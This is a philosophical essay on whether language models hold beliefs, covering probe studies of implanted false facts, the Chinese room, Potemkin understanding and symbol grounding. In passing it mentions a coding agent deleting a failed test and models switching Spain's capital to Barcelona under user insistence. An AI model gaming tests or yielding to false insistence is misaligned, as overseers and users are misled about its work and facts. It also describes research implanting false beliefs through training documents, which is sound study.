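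Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models "knew" all along that the claims were false. The models may instead have believed the prompt, but only weakly. A cook who has read about a new oven temperature in one notice should give it up more readily than one she has read in hundreds of cookbooks. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen such beliefs by training models on documents that assume whatever false fact the prompt contains. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models were still worse at resisting push-back than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

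Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the most fragile, even after training. Gravity is a quarter as strong at twice the distance, but one model learned an inverse cube law, which would make it an eighth as strong. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find what was false in a text that stated the law, it correctly picked it out.

This is the clearest sign so far that two states lie behind the conflicting answers. As with David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street, the situation predicts which state the model relies on. However, asking the model to find what is false implies that something is false. A person with only one belief about gravity, held with slight doubt, might also pick out the sentence about gravity if every other sentence looked safer. A fairer test would ask whether the text contained any mistakes.

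### Information that is not a belief

Slocum and colleagues also used probes, and the results depended on how they trained the probes. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. This held even for claims that appeared only in the prompt, which the models often stopped asserting when challenged.

The researchers used a stricter probe to search for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted twenty false facts and twenty true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested whether the probe could recognise a fact left out of the probe's training. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

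Slocum and colleagues warn against inferring that the model secretly disbelieved the claims the probe detected. The probe partly used a feature for how normal a text is, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have detected where the model learned a claim, which the model could still believe, just as a person can believe something they remember reading in an unusual newspaper.

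*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* gives an example of the opposite mistake, in which a probe finds the truth but not a belief. An uncle is always wrong about whether share prices will rise or fall, so his nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them, since he invests his own money the other way. A probe can likewise extract accurate information from a model that doesn't use it, or uses it quite differently.

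Changing the state and observing what the model does can expose this mistake, but even a successful intervention can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose pushing a state towards "true" makes a model say that people use only a tenth of their brains. The state might represent that the claim is true, or only that people often make it. To find out which, researchers would have to test how else the state affects the model's behavior, for example whether the model still recommends the right treatment for a patient with a brain injury.

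*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out the general method. Researchers take an inner state that might be a belief and check how far it performs the functions that belief has in everyday psychology. This requires evidence from behaviour, because functions such as drawing conclusions and guiding choices show in what a system does. Some accounts of belief require no inner representation, and on those accounts a model could fail every probe and still believe that penguins cannot fly.

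## Whether believing a sentence requires understanding it

Argument B has two premises: that believing what a sentence says requires understanding the sentence, and that language models understand nothing.

Believing what a sentence says differs from believing that the sentence is true. Suppose a tourist in Hungary speaks no Hungarian. A guide she trusts points to "A Tisza kiáradt" in a newspaper and tells her only that it is true. She now believes that the sentence is true, but she doesn't believe what it says, which is that the river Tisza has flooded, so she may still set off for a picnic on its bank. Another tourist, who sees the flood himself, believes that the river has flooded but has no opinion about the sentence.

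The first premise is hard to deny when someone understands nothing of a sentence, but most people have beliefs they understand only in part.

### How little understanding people get by with

A man who gave up physics at fourteen may accept that *E* = *mc*² because physicists say so. He couldn't work out that a gram of matter corresponds to

0.001 × (3 × 10⁸)² = 9 × 10¹³ joules,

and a figure a million times smaller wouldn't surprise him. He believes that the equation is true and that energy and mass are somehow related. It is doubtful whether he believes what a physicist believes.

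In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it is in his wrists and fingers. He then tells his doctor he fears it has spread to his thigh. Arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so the patient has partly misunderstood the word, but Burge thought he still believes he has arthritis in his thigh. When the doctor corrects him, he gives up this belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Burge concluded that what someone believes depends partly on how other people use the words he uses. The patient's fear is about his thigh, which fits badly with the objection that his mistaken belief is only about the word "arthritis".

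Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each was much the same, but when he said "elm" he referred to elms, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the two apart. He could therefore believe that a disease was killing elms without being able to recognize an elm.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thought that people hold half-understood beliefs differently from beliefs they understand. Suppose a student hears from a revered teacher that the unconscious is structured like a language, but cannot say what would make this true. On Sperber's account, she fully believes that her teacher is right, and she keeps the puzzling sentence inside that belief, rather like a quotation. This makes her more like the tourist than like Burge's patient. François Recanati replied in 1997 that her thought does have a definite content, which is whatever the teacher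 means, even though she doesn't know what that is.

All these people understand most of the words they use. Burge's patient knows what a thigh is, and Putnam knew what a tree is. Someone who relied on experts for every word couldn't follow the experts' explanations. So a believer can understand a particular sentence poorly, but it doesn't follow that she could understand nothing. Relying on others also involves accepting the right corrections. The patient accepted a doctor's correction about medicine, whereas the models changed their answer for Spain's capital to Barcelona merely because a user insisted.

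### Whether a believer needs the concept of belief

Animals seem to have beliefs without understanding any sentences. In an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. We would naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak.

Davidson denied this in 1982, in a paper on whether animals can be rational. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, he asked, does the dog believe that the cat is in the oldest tree? He thought that nothing in the dog's behaviour could settle such questions. He also argued that a believer must have the concept of belief:

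1. A creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise. A man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty.
2. To be surprised, he must realise that what he believed was false.
3. To realise this, he must have the concept of a belief, which can be true or false.
4. Only a creature that communicates with others in language can have that concept.
5. So only such a creature can have beliefs.

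The second step seems too strong. A dog that sniffs around the place where its bowl usually stands has apparently noticed that something is missing, and it doesn't need to think about its own beliefs to notice this. Children usually begin to pass the standard tests of understanding false beliefs at around age four, but a two-year-old who looks for her shoes under the bed plausibly believes that they are there.

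Davidson's requirement might exclude dogs and two-year-olds while admitting some language models, which constantly write about beliefs. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested fifteen models on 13,000 questions about fact, belief and knowledge. In one kind of question, a user stated a false belief and asked whether he held it, and the models confirmed that he did only 54.4 per cent of the time. When a user wrote that he believed cracking his knuckles would give him arthritis, and asked whether he believed this, GPT-4o answered that it was impossible to determine. The models did better on questions about other people's beliefs, answering 80.7 per cent correctly. If they had simply lacked the concept of belief, they should have done badly on both. They may have taken the user's question as a request to check the claim about knuckles.

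A defender of Argument B can reasonably require a believer to understand a sentence well enough to draw some conclusions from it and recognise some good reasons for giving it up. Requiring a correct definition would exclude Burge's patient, requiring the ability to recognise examples would exclude Putnam, and requiring the concept of belief would exclude the two-year-old. Under the modest requirement, Argument B succeeds only if models lack even this much understanding.

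### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. It is a thought experiment:

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English.
2. People outside pass in more symbols, which, unknown to him, are questions in Chinese.
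3. The instructions tell him which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's.
4. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks. So it doesn't understand Chinese just by running the program either.

For a language model, the instructions would mostly be arithmetic. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so a man doing one a second would take over 4,000 years to produce a single token. This makes it harder to trust an intuition that comes from picturing a man with a book, though it doesn't refute Searle, whose point is about what running a program could ever achieve.

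The systems reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and the symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, Searle answered by having the man memorise everything and do all the steps in his head. The man then contains the entire system, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

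Suppose someone asks this man in English where his sister lives, and he says Leeds. Someone else asks in written Chinese, and by following the memorised rules he writes the symbols for Chengdu, without knowing that he has named a city. When he says in English that he understands no Chinese, he is right about himself. But a supporter of the systems reply can say that a second thinker, with its own apparent beliefs about a sister, now depends on the same brain. Searle would find this absurd, and he could fairly object that it assumes what his opponents have to prove. But his own argument also assumes, without proof, that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing he carries out can understand it either.

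Searle's argument also does not by itself establish the premise that models understand nothing. He held that brains produce understanding through their causal powers, and that a machine with equivalent powers would understand too. To reach the premise, one must also assume that language models lack such powers.

### Understanding as relations among symbols

Searle argues that manipulating symbols by their form can never give them meaning, a view often summarized as "syntax is not enough for semantics". William Rapaport's *Yes, She Was!* (2010) clarifies his opposing theory, "syntactic semantics", which he had illustrated with the case of Helen Keller. Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, realized at a water pump that the letters her teacher was spelling into one hand named what was flowing over the other. Both the letters and the water reached her as signals in the same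 nervous system, so connecting the word with the water meant connecting two items inside her. Rapaport holds that a rich enough network of such connections can amount to understanding.

The instructions that Searle's man follows also connect symbols to one another, and he learns no Chinese from them. A supporter of Rapaport could answer that we should examine the whole system's network, which brings us back to the systems reply. A better objection to applying the theory to language models is that Keller's network contained sensations as well as words.

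In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (2025), Rapaport writes that it is "not at all clear" that models understand. But he resists the popular argument that a model cannot mean anything because it only strings words together by their probabilities. At a similar level of description, a brain only fires neurons, and almost everyone agrees that this produces meaning.

### Three senses of understanding

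People disagree about this partly because they use "understanding" to mean different things. One meaning is *competent use*. Someone who understands "uneven" in this sense can predict what will happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, a problem Rothschild (2024) gave to GPT-4o in *Language and Thought*. He argues that models reason competently across many subjects and that they can't do this just by copying, because most conversations appear nowhere in their training text. Descartes thought in 1637 that no machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever people said to it. Models clearly understand a good deal in this sense.

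*Inner representation* is more demanding. According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), to understand something is to have a mental model that reflects its structure. A person without one can get perfect marks in an exam but is likely to fail when the questions change. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), people and AI models solved visual puzzles and stated the rules they had used. About 5 per cent of the people's rules that gave correct answers were not the ones the puzzles' designers intended, compared with about 19 per cent of the models'.

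The third sense is *conscious grasp*, the experience of a sentence as meaningful. Searle's example is persuasive largely because we imagine being the man and finding that the symbols mean nothing to us. He can use them competently and might even have a detailed mental map of how they combine, but he doesn't experience them as meaningful.

Belief doesn't seem to require conscious grasp, at least not all the time. A woman fast asleep still believes that her brother lives in Leeds. For belief, dispositionalists and interpretationists require competent use, and representationalists require an inner representation that the believer uses. Only accounts that treat experience as part of belief, like Schwitzgebel's, give conscious grasp a role, and even he allows that someone without it can be an in-between believer.

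Argument B has a serious problem when its defender relies on Searle. The claim that belief requires understanding is most plausible if understanding means competent use or inner representation. Searle's Chinese room supports the claim that models don't understand mainly if understanding means conscious grasp. If "understanding" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

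### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Some critics argue that models fail even at competent use. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that broke the scheme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

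The researchers compare this with how people misunderstand. A woman who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define the haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes. A single question is enough to expose her. Formally, let an interpretation *f* of a concept assign 1 to everything it counts as correct and 0 to everything else, and let *f*\* be the right interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set *S* of questions for which, if *f* is an interpretation a human might have,

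*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*.

A model has "potemkin understanding" (named after the fake villages of Russian legend) if it answers every question in *S* correctly but its interpretation is not *f*\*.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then had each model use the concepts it had defined correctly. The models misclassified examples about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to write an example, and equally often when asked to edit one so that it did or did not fit the concept.

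The researchers tested whether the models misunderstood each concept consistently or had no consistent understanding of it. They asked the models for examples and non-examples of the concept, then asked in a separate query whether each item was an example. In another test, the models started from exam questions they had answered correctly. They wrote related questions, answered them, and graded their own answers along with some deliberately wrong ones. The paper doubles the error rates on both tests so that 1 means guessing, but the table gives the undoubled percentages.

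| Model | Disagreed with itself about its own example | Graded its own answer unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons first) | 2 | 25 |
| o3-mini (reasons first) | 2 | 33 |

Mancoridis and colleagues regard the last column as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because when an answer and its grade conflict, at least one must be wrong. But a model can make a mistake without misunderstanding the concept. It could know what a second cousin is and still lose count of the generations in a complicated family.

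*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers didn't give the tasks to a human control group. The post also complains that doubling makes the error rates look worse. It halves all of them, although among the three main tasks the paper had doubled only the classification rate. Its author still thinks that people would have done better than the models. The lack of a control group is the most serious problem, because the paper claims that no human would give this combination of answers. Mancoridis and colleagues did check whether definitions were too easy a test of understanding by also requiring correct classifications, but this improved the models' results on further questions only modestly.

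Even without a human comparison, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models understand nothing. A model that classifies 72 per cent of examples correctly, where guessing would get 50 per cent, and writes a correct example 60 per cent of the time has a partial grasp of the concept. That may be enough to meet the same modest requirement that Burge's patient meets.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on models from 2026. Several newer studies have found related gaps:

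- GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with their reasoning switched off, were better at judging whether an answer was acceptable than at listing the acceptable answers themselves, according to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026). Each model nearly closed the gap on one simple kind of task, but both still had a large gap on code.
- In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models had to work out the laws of an invented world in which force equals mass times velocity. GPT-5.5 found the right rules in all five of its trials but wrote them down in a redundant, disorganised way in three. In four of five trials, Gemini fell back on the real law, that force equals mass times acceleration.
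- In one test in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model identified what a person in a story knew or believed 99.4 per cent of the time, but used this correctly to predict or judge the person's behaviour only 27.5 per cent of the time. The study found that such gaps were partly recoverable, so some of the models' failures came from not using what they had.

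### Missing one's own contradictions

A model may miss a contradiction in its own answers because it doesn't understand them or because it hasn't compared them. In the tests with separate queries, the model had no record of having written the example, so it could not detect the contradiction.

People miss their own contradictions in similar conditions, even when they understand the questions. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve reasoning problems and justify their answers, then showed them one of their own answers and arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument. In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues secretly reversed two of people's answers to a survey about morality, then asked them to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite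 of what they had said minutes earlier.

The people in Trouche's study were more likely to reject their own arguments when the arguments were bad, so they were partly correcting themselves. The Potemkin study's incoherence score doesn't distinguish a model that rejects its own bad examples from one that rejects its good ones. When GPT-4o recognised that its poem didn't rhyme, it contradicted what it had just written. It needed a grasp of rhyme to do this, and it had failed to use that grasp while writing.

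## Whether words never tied to experience can express beliefs

A cook who believes that the soup needs salt can taste it and find out that she was wrong. A language model might write in one conversation that a spoonful of salt is right for a pot of soup and in another that it is far too much, but it never tastes any soup. Some critics think this is enough to show that the model's words can't express beliefs. They argue that a system that learned from text alone has never seen, touched or acted on anything its words are about, so it has no experience to check its claims against, and contradicting itself has no consequences for it.

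This gives Argument B, that models believe nothing because they understand nothing, a basis that doesn't depend on how well models perform. A model could define and use "salt" perfectly and still have connected the word only with other words. The view could also explain the contradictions that Argument A starts from. People's beliefs about soup stay roughly consistent because their experience of soup corrects them, while a system that has only text gets no such correction.

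### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. His best-known example resembles the Chinese room, with a dictionary in place of the instructions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell it roughly like this:

1. A learner who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese.
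2. The learner looks up a word and finds a string of other symbols.
3. Looking those up leads only to more symbols.
4. However long this continues, the learner never gets from a symbol to the thing it stands for.

Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes". On this view, people can learn a great deal from words, but only after a few of those words have gained a meaning from something other than words.

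Unlike the learner with the dictionary, who must treat words as arbitrary shapes, a language model represents words that occur in similar contexts with similar lists of numbers. Its list for "soup" is closer to its list for "stew" than to its list for "carburettor". Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem remains, because relations between lists of numbers seem no better than relations between symbols at connecting the word "soup" to actual soup.

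Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020:

1. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable.
2. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which.
3. It cuts the cable and replies to one of the castaways in the other's place. It handles small talk well.
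4. The castaway then asks how to build a coconut catapult. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a catapult, so it should fail to give a sensible answer.

Models soon passed tests like this. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and GPT-4o's answer about the toilet roll on the uneven table required a similar grasp of how physical objects behave. The comparison isn't quite fair to Bender and Koller, because the internet contains many descriptions of catapults, while the octopus had read only the castaways' messages. But if the octopus represents a language model, its failure can no longer be the reason to deny that a model's words mean anything.

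Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore strengthen the story by supposing that the castaways might never notice the switch. The octopus's messages may still seem meaningless, but now only the reader's intuition supports this. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm intuition about the case. They think the octopus plainly carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what people will say about the catapult, but they find it unclear whether the octopus represents it. They add that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists infer the existence of things too small to see.

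As evidence that models can do something similar, they cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues from 2024. Networks of the type used in language models learned to predict symbols produced by a process with hidden states, and their inner activity came to encode how probable each hidden state was. Imagine a machine with a hidden switch that is equally likely to be up or down. It prints *a* 90 per cent of the time when the switch is up and 30 per cent of the time when it is down. After a single *a*, the probability that the switch is up is

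(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

A network trained only on the printed letters could learn to encode this figure without contact with the switch. But a hidden lever with the same probabilities would produce the same letters, so the text alone can't show whether the figure is about a switch or a lever.

### Representing nothing, or never being checked

Critics who call a model's words ungrounded may be making either of two claims:

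- *No content*: the model's inner states are not about anything in the world.
- *No correction*: the states are about things in the world, but nothing makes them respond to how those things are.

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two senses of grounding. They assume that models have states with content and ask what could make those states responsive to the truth.

If the first claim is correct, a model that writes that the soup needs more salt isn't mistaken about the soup, because nothing in the model is about soup. It could have neither true nor false beliefs, and its inner states could not contradict each other. The second claim allows for false beliefs, just as an old town map that shows a bridge that has since collapsed is wrong about the bridge, even though nothing will ever correct the map.

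A lack of correction doesn't by itself rule out belief. A sailor who has been alone at sea for months may believe that his football team is still in the first division. Nothing on the boat could show him that he was wrong, but he would change his mind if he saw a newspaper. To deny that a model has any beliefs, a critic must defend the first claim or explain why a state that the world has never corrected cannot be a belief. A theorist who thinks beliefs must have truth as their standard might try to explain this, but the sailor's case shows that present isolation is not enough to rule out belief.

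### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply to the first claim by suggesting that a model's words can be meaningful because the model belongs to our linguistic community. Putnam relied on that community to talk about elms, even though he couldn't recognise them. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium, which most people know only through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who worked with the metal. A model that learned the word from human writing would be another link in that chain.

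Putnam at least knew what a tree was, while the model borrows every word. This difference would be a serious problem if it left the model unable to follow explanations, but models can usually apply an explanation to a new case, though imperfectly. A speaker also doesn't seem to need direct contact with uranium to refer to it, since most people who refer to it have never touched it. The critic has a stronger objection if borrowing a word requires intending to use it as others do. A parrot that repeats "uranium" doesn't refer to the metal, and whether a model has such intentions is as disputed as whether it has beliefs.

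Even successful borrowing would not be enough for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French but reads French sentences aloud phonetically. Whether her sentences mean anything is a separate question from whether she has beliefs. If a model's words refer as ours do, its two sentences about salt really contradict each other, as Argument A requires, but the model need not believe either of them.

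### Relations among concepts, and colour without sight

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill gave a different reply in 2022, arguing that much of a word's meaning comes from how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts, and that a model could learn these relations from text. This is most plausible for words such as "and", which don't refer to anything we could point at. Someone who knows that "It is cold" and "It is wet" together imply "It is cold and wet", and that "It is cold and wet" implies each of them, seems to know all there is to know about "and".

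Colour is a harder test, because it seems impossible to learn from words. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, which had learned from text alone. The researchers gave it examples that paired the names of colours with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen emits to show them. When the examples included only reds, GPT-3 could still predict the numbers for blues. It could also do a similar task about directions on a grid, even when the researchers rotated the grid so that the usual labels no longer fitted, so it was probably not just repeating memorised answers.

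People born blind also learn about colour largely from what others say. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and they gave similar explanations. A blind woman who believes that her coat is red has a real belief about its colour, which is false if the coat is green.

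The blind woman's case shows that the word "red" doesn't have to be tied to the experience of seeing red, but not that a believer could have no experience of any kind. She can feel the coat, knows that it has a surface, and can ask a friend who is looking at it. A model that learned only from text has none of this to connect its colour words with.

Relations also leave open what the words refer to. If twelve hues are spaced evenly around a circle, a learner who knows only how far apart each pair of colour words should be could match the words to the hues in 12 × 2 = 24 ways, because the circle of words can be turned to any of twelve positions and also flipped over without changing any distance. If something fixes "red" to red, only two matchings remain. If something also fixes a second word, and its hue isn't directly opposite red, only one remains. Real colours are less regular, so fewer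 matchings would fit, but the example shows how relations can determine what nearly all the words refer to once one or two are tied to their hues in some other way.

Patel and Pavlick's examples may not provide those fixed points, because the three numbers are themselves text, and they are connected with colours only because people build screens that turn them into light. A photograph of an identical twin raises the same problem. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that it resembles both twins perfectly but is a photograph of only one, because only one caused it. A word or an inner state seems to need a causal connection to a particular thing, as well as the right relations, to be about that thing.

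### Whether training supplies the connection

Models are causally connected to the world, though indirectly. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's inner states. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why the causal chain must be short. The thing represented also need not be the cause of what represents it. A falling barometer represents an approaching storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both.

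On its own, this argument is too broad, because it also applies to a dictionary, whose entry for "cat" was caused by cats. Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for a state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

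The second condition explains how a state can be wrong. Smoke usually carries information about fire, but smoke from a theatre's smoke machine is not a mistake. A toad has a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with this state caught more flies and left more offspring. If the state becomes active when nothing is there, it has failed to do what evolution selected it to do.

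Training could give a model's inner states functions, as evolution did for the toad's. Suppose that one state tends to be active when a text is about a poisonous mushroom, and that it survives training because it helps the model give the accurate answers that developers reward. Its function is then to track which mushrooms are poisonous, so if it becomes active for a chanterelle, it misrepresents the chanterelle as poisonous. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough to give states such functions. The clearest cases are board games, where a state that tracks the pieces helps a model predict the next move.

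It is less clear that the state would track poison. Raters reward answers they believe, so the state might instead track which mushrooms people warn each other about. In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly "alien" and don't match human concepts. This would complicate Argument A. A model could write that a mushroom is safe and later that it is deadly, and the states behind the two sentences might not conflict, because neither state would be about quite the same thing as the English words.

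A reader of the post objects that an industrial controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature, would meet the same conditions, since engineers also tune its inner states so that it works. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they claim only that some of a model's states have content, not that the model understands anything or has a mind. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them about which kind of grounding matters but says the problem remains unsolved. If Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument succeeds, it shows that some of a model's states have content. Showing that the model has beliefs would require a further argument about what it does with those states.

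### Models that see, run code and act

Many current models take in images as well as text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this is not the connection that Harnad wanted, and that taking in images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In their thought experiment, millions of people receive a brain implant at birth that records everything they see, hear, feel and do, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings from the seconds before. Its word for soup would be linked to the look, smell and warmth of soup, but the network would still have dealt only with recordings. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does, but they treat this as a difference of degree.

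Rothschild gives another reason not to assume that sensory detail is what a text-trained model lacks. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, as much as 36 seconds of very low-quality video. Language leaves out almost everything and keeps the facts that people care about. He argues that this makes general reasoning feasible for a computer, and that only systems trained extensively on language have so far been good at it.

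Besides having sensations of soup, the cook could act on her belief and find out whether it was right. Some newer systems can do this in a limited way.

| System | What can reveal a mistake | Where the correction goes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with text only | objections from the user | the context window |
| Chatbot that can search | documents it finds | the context window |
| Coding agent | error messages and failed tests | the context window and the files it edits |
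| Robot controlled by a model | camera images and failed movements | the weights during training, the model's input afterwards |

Robots are a clearer case than search, which only gives a model more text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, the position of the robot's body and records of its movements. Training preserves some of their inner states because those states help the robot choose movements that succeed. If such a state represents a mug as ten centimetres to the left of its actual position, the gripper misses it.

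A contradiction can also make a program fail when it runs. Suppose a coding agent writes one part of a program to put the day first in dates and another part to expect the month first. The program will store 3 April as 03/04 and read it back as 4 March. When it reaches 25 April, it will read 25 as the month and stop with an error. The agent can read the error message, find the two conflicting assumptions and change one of them. Running code thus gives a model a little of the feedback that people get from living in a consistent world.

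This is a real form of correction, but it usually doesn't last. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that current agents tend to start each session with no memory of the last, so an agent that sorted out the dates on Monday may confuse them again on Tuesday. They also note that users set the agents' goals and that small changes to a prompt can alter their behaviour. An agent that responds to a failed test by deleting it has also learned nothing about dates. These are good reasons to doubt that an agent has stable beliefs that persist between sessions, but weaker reasons to deny that it believes something about the program while repairing it.

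The correction is also limited by subject. Running programs does not help check a model's answers about how much salt a soup needs, because the model has still never tasted soup. If feedback from the world is what keeps beliefs consistent, models should contradict themselves less about code they can run than about equally difficult matters they cannot test. Researchers could check this by asking a model the same questions with and without its tools, in separate conversations, and comparing how often its answers conflict.

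### Grounding without experience

The complaint that a model has "never seen or touched" anything combines a lack of grounding with a lack of experience, but a system can have one without the other. A sorting machine with a camera that can separate red tomatoes from green ones has grounding, because its inner states are tied to the colour of the tomatoes, but few people would say that it experiences red. Conversely, a creature might have vivid sensations that nothing outside it reliably caused, and so have experience without grounding.

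If a critic means grounding by "experience," the argument depends on how a system learned and what it is connected to. It is strong against a base model, weaker against a chatbot trained for accuracy, and weaker still against a robot or a coding agent within the area where the world can correct it. A critic who means conscious experience, however, can dismiss cameras and failed tests as irrelevant. Wolfgang Stegemann, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, is similarly firm about understanding. He argues that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle.

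That position is consistent, but it no longer depends on models learning from text, since it would apply equally to a robot that had spent years in a kitchen. It also assumes that belief requires experience or some other ingredient that causal connections can't provide, which most of the main theories of belief reject. The critic who began with the cook needs to assume only that belief requires grounding. Tasting the soup mattered because it could show the cook that she was wrong about the salt, whatever the taste was like for her.
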